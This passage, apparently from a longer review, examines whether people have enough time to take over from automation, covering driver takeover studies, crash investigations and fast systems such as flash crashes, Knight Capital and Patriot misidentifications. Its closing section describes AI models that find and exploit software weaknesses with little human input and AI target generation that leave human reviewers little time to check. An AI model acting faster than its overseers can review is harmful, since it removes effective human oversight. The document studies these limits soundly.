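The estimate for the slowest drivers depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. If the times themselves formed a bell curve, the share of drivers who had not acted after 7 seconds would hardly change, at 7%, but the share after 10 seconds would be 0.1% instead of 1.2%. Distributions that look similar near the average can give very different rates of rare failures, and only a very large number of recorded takeovers could show which is right.

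These drivers also had 20 seconds, so they were in no hurry. Zhang and colleagues' statistical model allows a rough correction for this, because its mean takeover times are 20% shorter with a budget of 8 to 15 seconds than with a longer one, and 37% shorter with a budget of 8 seconds or less. If every driver sped up by those proportions, the share failing to act within 7 seconds would fall from 8% to 0.6%, and the share without a 4-second buffer in a 10-second budget would fall from 16% to 6%.

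The corrected figures are probably closer to what would happen after an urgent request, but they assume that hurrying does not lengthen the manoeuvre, which Gold and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt. The data also combine all four kinds of weather, so they do not describe a driver on a clear day.

### How large the buffer should be

The evidence for a 4-second buffer is weak. Li, Wang and colleagues tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds in 2021. Liang and colleagues' 2026 review describes 4 seconds as the shortest buffer that kept collisions below a set rate, but their 2025 paper reports that, in what appears to be the same test, drivers completed every takeover and liked 4 seconds best. The figure works as an illustration, but a car maker would need stronger evidence to choose it.

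In their review, Liang and colleagues estimated a longer buffer. They took ten experiments whose researchers had recommended a time budget and subtracted the typical takeover time from each recommendation. The buffers averaged 6.0 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. If that is right, most of a good time budget is for what happens after the driver begins to act, although researchers have put far more effort into measuring and shortening the time before that.

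But the 6-second average partly depends on which budgets the researchers tested. In eight of the ten experiments, they recommended the longest budget they had tried, or a longer one. Testing only 4 and 7 seconds, for example, can show that 7 is better than 4, but not whether 9 would be better still. One recommended budget, 15 seconds, also raises the average, which would be 5.3 seconds without it.

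In a 2025 experiment, Liang and colleagues studied the buffer directly by having 57 people each take over nine times at 100 km/h while doing memory tasks of varying difficulty. They report that buffers of about 5 to 6 seconds gave the best combination of safety and comfort. Heavier traffic made drivers brake harder, come closer to a collision and feel less satisfied.

However, every takeover request in that experiment came 7 seconds before the obstacle, so only drivers who responded within 1 or 2 seconds had a buffer of 5 or 6 seconds left. Those drivers may have driven well because they were alert or skilled. To find out whether a larger buffer helps slow drivers, researchers would have to vary the time between the request and the obstacle.

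Liang and colleagues propose in their review that outcomes improve as the time budget grows, then slowly decline beyond some point. A driver who sees nothing wrong after an early request may take it for a false alarm or return to a film. In one experiment cited in the 2025 paper, drivers were most satisfied with an interval of 7 seconds and paid more attention to their other task when they had 9 seconds.

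The evidence for the rising side of the curve is much stronger than for the falling side. The review presents the curve as a qualitative proposal that still needs testing, and much of the decline it describes concerns comfort and efficiency. Some results favor longer time budgets, such as an experiment by Yin and Pan in which older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. The best budget also depends on speed. Tanshi and Söffker found that 7 seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

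Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its current driver will need to take over, add a buffer, and time the request accordingly. Cameras and sensors could detect whether the driver is looking at a screen or has both hands full. A less ready driver needs more warning, which the car can give only if it detects the problem early enough. If a crash is hidden behind the vehicle in front, even a perfect prediction of takeover time would not give the driver more time to respond.

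### What simulators cannot show

In 2019, almost everything known about takeover time came from simulators. Martens and Zhang count only three experiments on public roads and two on test tracks among the 129. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times did not differ significantly between basic and more realistic simulators. This supports using basic simulators, but it does not show that takeover times in either kind match those on a road.

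Simulators could bias takeover times in either direction. Drivers who are in no danger may feel less need to hurry, but drivers in an experiment on automation also expect something to happen. In some records, takeover times from real cars differ from simulator times. Zhang and colleagues trust simulators more for the direction of an effect than for its size in seconds. On that view, simulator results are good evidence that holding a phone slows drivers down, but the figure of 1.33 seconds is a less safe basis for designing a car.

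Most simulated drives are also too short to reproduce the state of someone whose car has been driving itself for hours. Li and colleagues asked drivers to take over after one minute of automated driving, and Liang and colleagues after 30 to 60 seconds, so the drivers had little time to become bored or drowsy. In Victor and colleagues' study, one driver had fallen asleep after half an hour, and Level 3 drivers have less need to stay alert because they do not have to watch the road.

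Zhang and colleagues say their analysis cannot determine what time budget is safe or how likely a crash is. Crashes come from extreme delays. These happen when a driver is asleep or ill, which might be once in 100,000 takeovers. Their 4,556 participants probably did not include a single such case. If every car in a fleet of 100,000 issued one takeover request, there would be about one.

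## Road trials, vehicle records and crash investigations

Some drivers take over much faster in real cars than in simulators. Companies that test self-driving cars in California report each year on disengagements, when the automation switched off or the driver switched it off. According to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019), the early reports also had to state how long the driver took to resume control. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi (2019) analysed the records from 2014 to 2017. Liang and colleagues report that this analysis covered 1,143 takeovers at four manufacturers, with mean times from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds. The average in Zhang and colleagues' 129 experiments, nearly all in simulators, was 2.72 seconds.

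The four company means range from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, so their unweighted average cannot be lower than 1.40 seconds. The 1.14-second average must therefore count each takeover equally, and most of the takeovers probably came from companies whose drivers responded quickly.

Unlike customers in a Level 3 car, those drivers were also paid to watch the road, so they had no phone to put down and did not have to work out what was happening. Uber told its operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake. Test drivers also expect failures, because their job is to find them. Their average reaction time is a fair estimate of how soon an alert person with hands ready can begin to act, but it is far too short for someone who has been reading.

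### Trials with ordinary drivers

Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, tested 48 Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving. On a test track, 33 of them sat in a car that seemed to drive itself, though a hidden driver in the back seat controlled it. They were free to read or use a phone. After half an hour, the vehicle in front swerved around an inflatable car, as in Victor and colleagues' experiments on supervising drivers. Unlike in those experiments, the test car issued a takeover request, either 9 or 18 seconds before the obstacle. The other 15 participants steered with adaptive cruise control on.

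None of the 33 drivers crashed. With so few drivers, the true crash rate after a takeover request could still be as high as 9%, but that is well below the 28% of supervising drivers who hit the obstacle.

Drivers took about as long to look up, grasp the wheel and switch off the automation whether the takeover request came early or late. In simulators, people usually take longer when they have more time. The results may differ because this car showed both groups the same six-second countdown, and neither group knew how far away the obstacle was. Drivers who got the early request were therefore ready well before they reached the obstacle, and they began to brake before the vehicle in front had moved aside. Drivers who got the late request responded slightly later than those using cruise control.

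Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues found in *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* that all their participants switched off the automation within 10 seconds of a request. The order of their actions varied, and where they were looking when the request came mattered more than how many requests they had already had. A Mercedes-Benz Level 3 car allows drivers 10 seconds to take over, so a driver who took that long would have no time left for a manoeuvre, though the participants might have been quicker in an emergency.

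*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests of two cars that drifted out of their lanes when their steering systems reached their limits. One car issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Even the professional test drivers needed about twice that long on average, so a driver who waited for the request would almost certainly have been too late to keep the car in its lane.

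### Takeovers in everyday driving

Drivers of Level 2 cars often take over without being asked to, because they dislike what the car is doing. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* presents 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each recording covers the ten seconds before and after the automation switched off. The researchers removed takeovers made simply to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light, and those whose context was unclear, which left 6,206.

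These recordings cannot give a takeover time because there is no takeover request to measure from. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the automation switched off. The recordings do show how dangerous the situation was before and after the switch-off. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision (the time until impact if neither vehicle changed speed) was lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

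Part of this is unavoidable, since a car keeps closing in until its brakes have slowed it enough. But it supports the case for a takeover buffer, because the danger can keep growing after the driver takes control.

The researchers also fitted a model to how drivers braked after taking over, then used it to predict how a person would have driven in the seconds before the takeover. Takeovers were more likely when the vehicle ahead was growing larger in the windscreen faster than the model predicted. This suggests many drivers were watching and stepped in when the car let the gap to the vehicle ahead close more than they would have.

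This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from an unusual group. Many of the recordings came from volunteers who had fitted their cars with openpilot, a driver-assistance system that can also record the car's own driver-assistance system in use. These volunteers are probably more interested in automation than most owners, and may supervise it more carefully. The recordings include no video of the driver's face, so they cannot show how attention changes as an owner gets used to a car. They also start from a takeover, so we can learn little from them about drivers who should have taken over and never did, who appear instead in crash investigations.

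### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automation, had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h), with one operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

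| Time before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects Herzberg | Still looking down |
| 3.9 s | Leaves a curve, with Herzberg now in a driver's normal field of view | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Predicts a collision but holds back from braking for 1 second | Still looking down |
| 1 s | Still holding back | Looks up at the road |
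| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and starts to slow down | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It alternated between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time the label changed, it predicted her path without using her previous positions. Uber had added the one-second delay so that the car would not brake violently for false alarms. The company relied on the operator to handle real emergencies, but the car gave no alert when the delay began.

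The operator's phone was streaming a television show. During the trip, the operator looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin braking. The lower figure counts from the end of the curve, because drivers on a bend seldom look beyond their own lane. It is slightly too cautious. The NTSB seems to have subtracted the full 2.1 seconds that the car needed to stop, but a car braking steadily to a halt covers only half the distance it would have covered at its original speed. At speed v and deceleration a, the last chance to stop before a fixed point comes when the car is

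v / (2a)

seconds away from it at its original speed. The car was travelling at 19.7 m/s and could brake at 9.0 m/s², which gives 1.1 seconds. The operator therefore had nearly 3 seconds after the curve.

This was probably enough time for someone watching the road with hands and feet ready, but the drivers who crashed in the Volvo experiments also had about three seconds, and nearly all of them were watching the road. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was truly imminent, and waiting to be sure would have used up part of the time available.

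Earlier in the same trip, the car alerted the operator that its automation was switching off, and the operator took control 3 seconds later. The operator could evidently respond to an alert, but the system did not predict the collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Even an immediate alert would have come too late for a 3-second response, so the operator could have saved Herzberg only by noticing her without a prompt.

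### Responsibility for the Tempe crash

Uber had made the operator's job harder about five months before the crash by reducing the number of operators in each car from two to one. The remaining operator also had to record unusual events on a tablet. Uber's cameras could have revealed the operator's phone use, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. The company had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving to avoid possible radar interference. When Thatcham Research, a British car-safety organisation, recreated the crash with a standard version of the same model, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

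NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because she was distracted by her phone. It lists as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing the road while impaired and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. In the full report, the NTSB also wrote of monitoring automation for failures that "humans are very poor at this task". These findings are compatible, because an operator can be at fault for watching television instead of monitoring even if people generally monitor poorly. Neither finding establishes how much an operator who had put the phone away would have missed.

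Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. In July 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Transport Topics' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*. ABC15, a Phoenix television station, reported that the conviction would become a misdemeanour if the operator completed probation.

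After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds. It also kept the Volvo's emergency braking on.

### Crashes with Tesla's Autopilot

One crash can't show whether drivers usually have time to respond. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 Tesla crashes in which Autopilot, a Level 2 system, was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Fourteen people died in those 211 crashes.

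Investigators had enough data on 109 of the frontal crashes to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 in which it was visible for at least 10 seconds. It was visible for between 2 and 5 seconds in 42 crashes and for less than 2 seconds in 8.

Most drivers responded very late or not at all. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators could identify the driver's response, the driver either never braked or braked less than a second before impact, and in 78% the same was true of steering. Among the crashes that investigators could time, the hazard rarely appeared as late as 1.5 seconds before impact, which would have left the driver little chance to respond sooner.

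Earlier in the investigation, NHTSA looked at crashes into emergency vehicles and other roadside scenes. Fortune (2022) reported that drivers should have seen the emergency vehicles an average of 8 seconds before impact. Many had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but did nothing. This fits the Volvo experiments, in which holding the wheel had no visible benefit. Autopilot disengaged an average of less than a second before impact, too late to serve as a warning.

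NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's warnings had not kept drivers engaged enough. It also criticised the name, which suggests that the system needs no supervision, and a design that switched off the automatic steering whenever the driver adjusted the wheel. Other companies' systems let the driver correct the steering and then resumed it. In December 2023 Tesla filed a recall to address the weak controls on driver engagement.

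That design appears to have contributed to another type of crash. In 55 cases, the driver seems to have switched off the automated steering by accident while the cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of these, the car crashed within five seconds. The drivers did not know they had taken over, so they had no reason to start steering.

### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways, but they must keep watching the road, and a camera checks where they are looking. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two night-time crashes in early 2024 in which Ford cars hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph. Three people died. Neither driver braked or steered, and neither car braked by itself.

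In San Antonio, Texas, a Honda had stopped in the middle lane of a lit, straight motorway. The Ford driver had a clear view of it for about 12 seconds but kept looking at the central screen for directions to a charging station. The NTSB gives two figures for the total time the driver looked at the road in the last five seconds, about one second and 0.4 seconds. The car had alerted the driver to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. But its five-second timer restarted after any glance ahead of at least 0.2 seconds, and the system classified the driver as attentive in the final seconds.

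The Ford driver could have seen the Honda without recognising the danger. Drivers don't expect a stationary car on an almost empty motorway, and from a distance its lights look like those of a moving one. The NTSB cites an experiment in which people watched very brief clips of traffic. When only 1% of clips contained a hazard, they missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards. However, the Ford driver had far longer to react than the participants had to spot a hazard, and another driver had just changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda.

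In Philadelphia, the Ford was travelling at about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit when it hit a car that had stopped behind a disabled vehicle. The monitoring system recorded the driver as looking ahead throughout the last five seconds before impact. A photograph taken two seconds before impact shows what looks like a phone in the driver's hand, above the steering wheel and in line with the road. The NTSB estimated that the driver's blood alcohol was roughly twice the legal limit. Newsday reported that the driver faced a charge of homicide while driving under the influence and that no trial date had been set.

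The road layout allowed a clear view of the stopped vehicles for about 5 seconds at the Ford's speed, or 7.9 seconds at the speed limit. But another car ahead of the Ford swerved around them shortly before the crash. The Ford's relevant recorder kept only two seconds of data, so the NTSB could not tell when that car moved aside or how long it had blocked the view.

The NTSB concluded that the San Antonio driver failed to respond because of distraction and overreliance on the automation, and the Philadelphia driver because of a combination of alcohol or drugs, probable phone use, overreliance and speeding. In March 2026 the NTSB called for stronger federal standards, better driver monitoring and changes to BlueCruise to reduce speeding. NHTSA has been separately investigating BlueCruise since 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

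### Which drivers had time to respond

The table uses the braking formula to compare these crashes. It assumes that the Fords could brake at 8 m/s², a reasonable figure for a dry road, and counts only drivers who stop, although some could have steered around the obstacle instead.

| Crash | Hazard in view | Last chance to stop | Time to notice, understand, decide and act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | 3.9 s | 1.1 s before impact | 2.8 s |
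| San Antonio | 12 s | 2.1 s before impact | 9.9 s |
| Philadelphia, at 71 mph | Up to 5 s | 2.0 s before impact | Up to 3 s |
| Philadelphia, at 45 mph | Up to 7.9 s | 1.3 s before impact | Up to 6.6 s |

The San Antonio driver clearly had time to react, and the Tempe operator probably did. In Philadelphia, speeding cut the available time by more than half, and the car ahead may have cut it further. The driver of that car avoided the stopped vehicles but lost control and hit the barriers, so even a sober driver at the Ford's speed might have crashed.

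In the 59 Autopilot crashes with at least 5 seconds of visibility, an attentive driver would usually have had time to respond. The 42 crashes with 2 to 5 seconds are harder to judge, because the outcome depends on speed and whether the next lane was free. In the 8 with less than 2 seconds, a driver at 70 mph could not have stopped for a stationary obstacle, though NHTSA notes that prompt braking could have made the impact less severe. Drivers also had very little time in another 53 Autopilot crashes, in which the car lost traction on a wet or slippery road and generally left its lane almost at once.

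In most of the crashes for which investigators could measure the time available, the drivers failed because they were not watching the road, or were watching without expecting to act, rather than because they reacted too slowly. Looking at the road a few seconds earlier would have helped all but a few of them more than a faster alert or quicker reflexes.

### What crash files leave out

Crash files leave out the hazards that drivers avoided, so they cannot show how often supervision fails. Suppose the drivers of one system miss 10 hazards out of 1,000 and the drivers of another miss 10 out of 20. If every miss causes a crash, both systems produce ten files, all involving a driver who responded late or not at all. In the Autopilot incidents, 82% of drivers braked late or never, but that figure covers only people who crashed, so it cannot be used to estimate how often people supervising Autopilot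 fail to brake.

Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Crash files would not include any collision that an operator prevented by braking. The driver who avoided the Honda in San Antonio is in a crash file only because someone else then hit the Honda.

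Many failures are also missing from the records. Tesla receives automatic data mostly from crashes in which airbags or similar devices deploy, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when an employee saw the driver's post on an owners' forum. Comparing reported crashes between manufacturers can therefore make the company that collects the most data look worse.

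None of these crashes involved a Level 3 car on sale to the public, so they cannot show how customers respond to takeover requests in an emergency. That evidence will take time. As of late 2026, Volkswagen and BYD are still testing Level 3 cars in China, and Ford plans to offer its first system that lets drivers look away in 2028, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026).

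## Case records of systems that act faster than people can respond

Most drivers whose crashes investigators could time had at least two seconds to act. A share price can collapse in 25 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), which is too fast for a person to intervene, however attentive. Other fast systems have left people a minute or more to respond, but the people still failed to prevent the harm.

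### How fast a person can respond

The quickest response psychologists measure is pressing one button when one expected signal appears. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of 1,469 adults in New Zealand, who pressed a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after the researchers subtracted delays in the monitor and the mouse. Just detecting the bull's-eye took about 131 milliseconds. Age added only about half a millisecond per year.

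People take longer when they have to choose a response. In *Age-related changes in motor planning for prior intentions*, participants pressed the left or right arrow key to match an arrow on the screen. Younger adults took an average of 365 milliseconds and older adults 414. Both averages may be slightly low because participants had to answer within half a second.

The time usually grows with the number of options, a pattern called Hick's law:

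T = T₀ + a × log₂(N)

N is the number of options, a is the extra time for each doubling of N, and T₀ is the part of the response time that doesn't depend on N. If T₀ is 200 milliseconds and a is 150, a person needs 350 milliseconds to choose between two options and 650 to choose among eight.

Practice mostly reduces *a*, which sets how much extra options slow a response. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites experiments in which well-trained people responded equally fast however many options they had. In the example, training could therefore bring the eight-option response down from 650 milliseconds towards 200, but not below. *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* describes T₀ as including unavoidable sensory delay, minimum decision time and movement time. Pressing a single button involves little else, so practice can improve it only slightly.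 *The Effects of Repeated Testing, Simulated Malingering, and Traumatic Brain Injury* reports no gain from repeating the test, although a few other studies found small ones.

People also get little practice with rare events. In most experiments, each signal comes up more often when there are fewer options, so the person is more likely to have seen it recently. When van 't Wout (2017), in *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects*, kept frequency and recency constant, the advantage of having fewer options shrank by about two-thirds. Someone supervising a reliable machine has usually not seen the fault recently, so they probably respond more slowly than laboratory averages suggest.

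*Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) cites an estimate that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. It gives about one second as the quickest time in which a person can notice such a cue and physically react in many activities.

A chess grandmaster can recognise a checkmate from having seen many, but even an expert has no such experience of an unfamiliar fault. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a 2026 brief from the US policy group ARI, draws on studies of drivers taking over from automation. It concludes that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds.

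| What the person has to do | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Press one button at an expected signal | 0.2 s |
| Choose between two keys | 0.4 s |
| Recognise a familiar danger and act | 1 s |
| Take in an unfamiliar traffic scene | 3 to 7 s |

Experts can make good use of very little time. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* reports that experts weighed their options even when they had less than a minute. It also notes that some events leave time only for a reflex, such as swerving to avoid a deer.

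### Price spikes lasting under 1.5 seconds

Johnson and colleagues searched millisecond records of US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They counted an event if the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8%, all in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such events, or about a dozen on a typical trading day.

The sizes of events lasting longer than a second followed the same statistical pattern as slower price movements. The pattern broke down when the researchers included shorter events, and the change was complete at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. They inferred that people still influence prices over periods longer than a second, but that computers alone set them over shorter periods. They argued that very fast trading programs have to be simple, so many end up using the same strategy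 and buying or selling together. Johnson called such a group a "cyber mob" in *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), a University of Miami press release on the published version of the study.

Later researchers doubted that explanation. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) found that in at least 60% of events, a single order caused the largest part of the price change. A large order can do this without programs reacting to one another. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021 among 100 heavily traded stocks. Before an event, the gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen, a sign that few orders were waiting. The paper concluded that any trader, human or machine, could set off a jump in such a thin market.

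The increase between 2014 and 2021 is also weak evidence that machines have made the problem worse, because 444 of the 2021 events occurred in American Airlines shares on a single day, when traders were rushing to buy back shares they had bet against. The match between the 650-millisecond threshold and the grandmaster's thinking time may be a coincidence.

Nobody can stop one of these events by watching prices, because a 25-millisecond crash is over before the brain has registered the first price movement. The damage is usually limited to one stock, but Braun and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of prices recovered completely within the next 100 trades. Exchanges can only set limits on trading beforehand or cancel trades afterwards.

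### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission investigated jointly. *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a summary of their report in the trade publication FOW, describes how a fund manager used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. The program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. By then, orders to buy SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, had fallen to a quarter of their morning level.

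At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange CME paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. According to IFM (2011), an educational body for the financial industry, an unusually wide gap between buying and selling prices caused the pause. The safeguard is meant to prevent a chain of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a set level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next.

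After the pause, selling eased and buyers returned. The E-Mini began to recover, followed by SPY. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, by which time prices were rising.

CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the recovery because it gave traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange had an interest in saying so, and nobody can know what prices would have done without the pause. However, FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well. The committee warned that five seconds could be too short if major news broke. The pause covered only the futures market, and at about the same time buyers began to disappear from the market in individual shares.

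Traders could cancel an order in seconds and had 13 minutes between the start of the program's selling and the pause, but they could not tell whether prices were falling because of an error, a single large seller or news they had not yet heard. Each firm saw only its own orders and the public prices, and explaining the fall required records from many firms. The regulators' staff published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) 12 days after the crash and took almost five months to complete the full report.

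### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after a faulty software update. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the regulator's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent customers' orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, which still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on the old program, so orders carrying that signal restarted it on the eighth server. The program relied on a count of the shares already traded to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had moved the counting function in 2005 and had not retested the program.

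The old program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight employees 97 emails mentioning the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior employees saw large positions building up in one account. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's $2 million limit, produced no automatic warnings and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, they could not quickly tell where the positions had come from.

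Knight's technology team tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began running the old program too.

The team misdiagnosed the fault, but they could have limited the loss without a correct diagnosis by disconnecting the system from the market. If the losses built up evenly, disconnecting after 5 minutes would have reduced them to about $51 million. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect the system. Employees may well have hesitated as a result, because the system normally handled about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares and a needless shutdown would have been expensive.

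### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

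ARI's brief gives the time as less than ten seconds but cites no source. The inquiry's figure is more credible because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries.

The Patriot crew could check the symbol on their screen and see whether the aircraft answered an electronic request to identify itself as friendly. The aircraft did not answer, probably because a power failure had disabled its equipment without warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio link through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area.

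Everything the crew could check supported the computer's mistaken classification of the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The board found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were far too broad, because they covered weapons from around the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have. It also concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

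Patriot units later shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the computer had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. US Army psychologist Hawley notes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that the F/A-18 and the friendly aircraft shot down earlier were 2 of the 11 targets that US Patriot units engaged during the invasion. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the operators' training did not cover this. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to track aircraft had "atrophied", as Bainbridge would have predicted.

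The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. With so many friendly aircraft, a large share of even a very accurate classifier's alarms will be false. If it misclassified one mission in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, and nearly a third of all alarms would be wrong.

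The board recommended giving operators more control. It also judged that Patriot had probably stopped all nine missiles, and that its largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack. Requiring crews to check more carefully would therefore protect friendly aircraft but put troops on the ground at some risk.

### Aircraft that pull up by themselves

A fighter pilot can pass out in a hard turn and be unable to respond to a warning. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system for such cases. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not pulled up, it rolls the aircraft upright and puts it into a climb. It intervenes only at almost the last moment, to avoid interfering with pilots flying low on purpose, and the pilot can override it.

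Keeping an F-16 from hitting the ground suits automation because the ground does not move and climbing is nearly always the right response. A Patriot battery has neither advantage, since its targets move and firing at the wrong one kills people. Automatic defences against rockets aimed at a vehicle are more like the F-16 system. ARI's brief notes that systems such as Trophy and Iron Fist destroy incoming rockets in milliseconds. ARI exempts them from its proposals for human review because they target projectiles already in flight.

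### AI in cyber operations and targeting

AI systems are giving people less time to defend computer networks. Anthropic describes its Mythos Preview model as able to find unknown software weaknesses and exploit them with little or no human input, according to a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security outlet. The article also cites the Zero Day Clock, which security researchers maintain to track the average time between the public disclosure of a weakness and the first observed attack that exploits it. That average fell below one month in 2025 and below one day in 2026, and the researchers project that it will fall to one minute by 2028.

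A day is plenty of time to approve one repair, so the current difficulty is the number of repairs that need testing and approval. If the average fell to the projected one minute, a person would have time to press "approve" but not to check what the repair would do.

ARI's brief cites reports that the US military used an Anthropic model, within a system called Maven, to generate targets in Iran. Senators have asked the defence secretary about civilian casualties. The brief does not report how long officers had to check each target, so we cannot tell from this case whether human review was too slow.

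### Three kinds of failure

| Case | Time available | What prevented a successful intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden price spikes | Under 1.5 s | Too short for a useful human response |
| Rockets fired at a vehicle | Milliseconds | Too short for any human response |
| F-16 with an unconscious pilot | Seconds | The pilot could not respond at all |
| Flash Crash | 13 min before the pause | Time to act, but not to understand |
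| Tornado | About 1 min | Time to act, but not to understand |
| Knight Capital | About 45 min | Enough time, but staff misdiagnosed the fault |

The F/A-18 shooting probably belongs with the Tornado, since the crew again had to judge a mistaken classification quickly.

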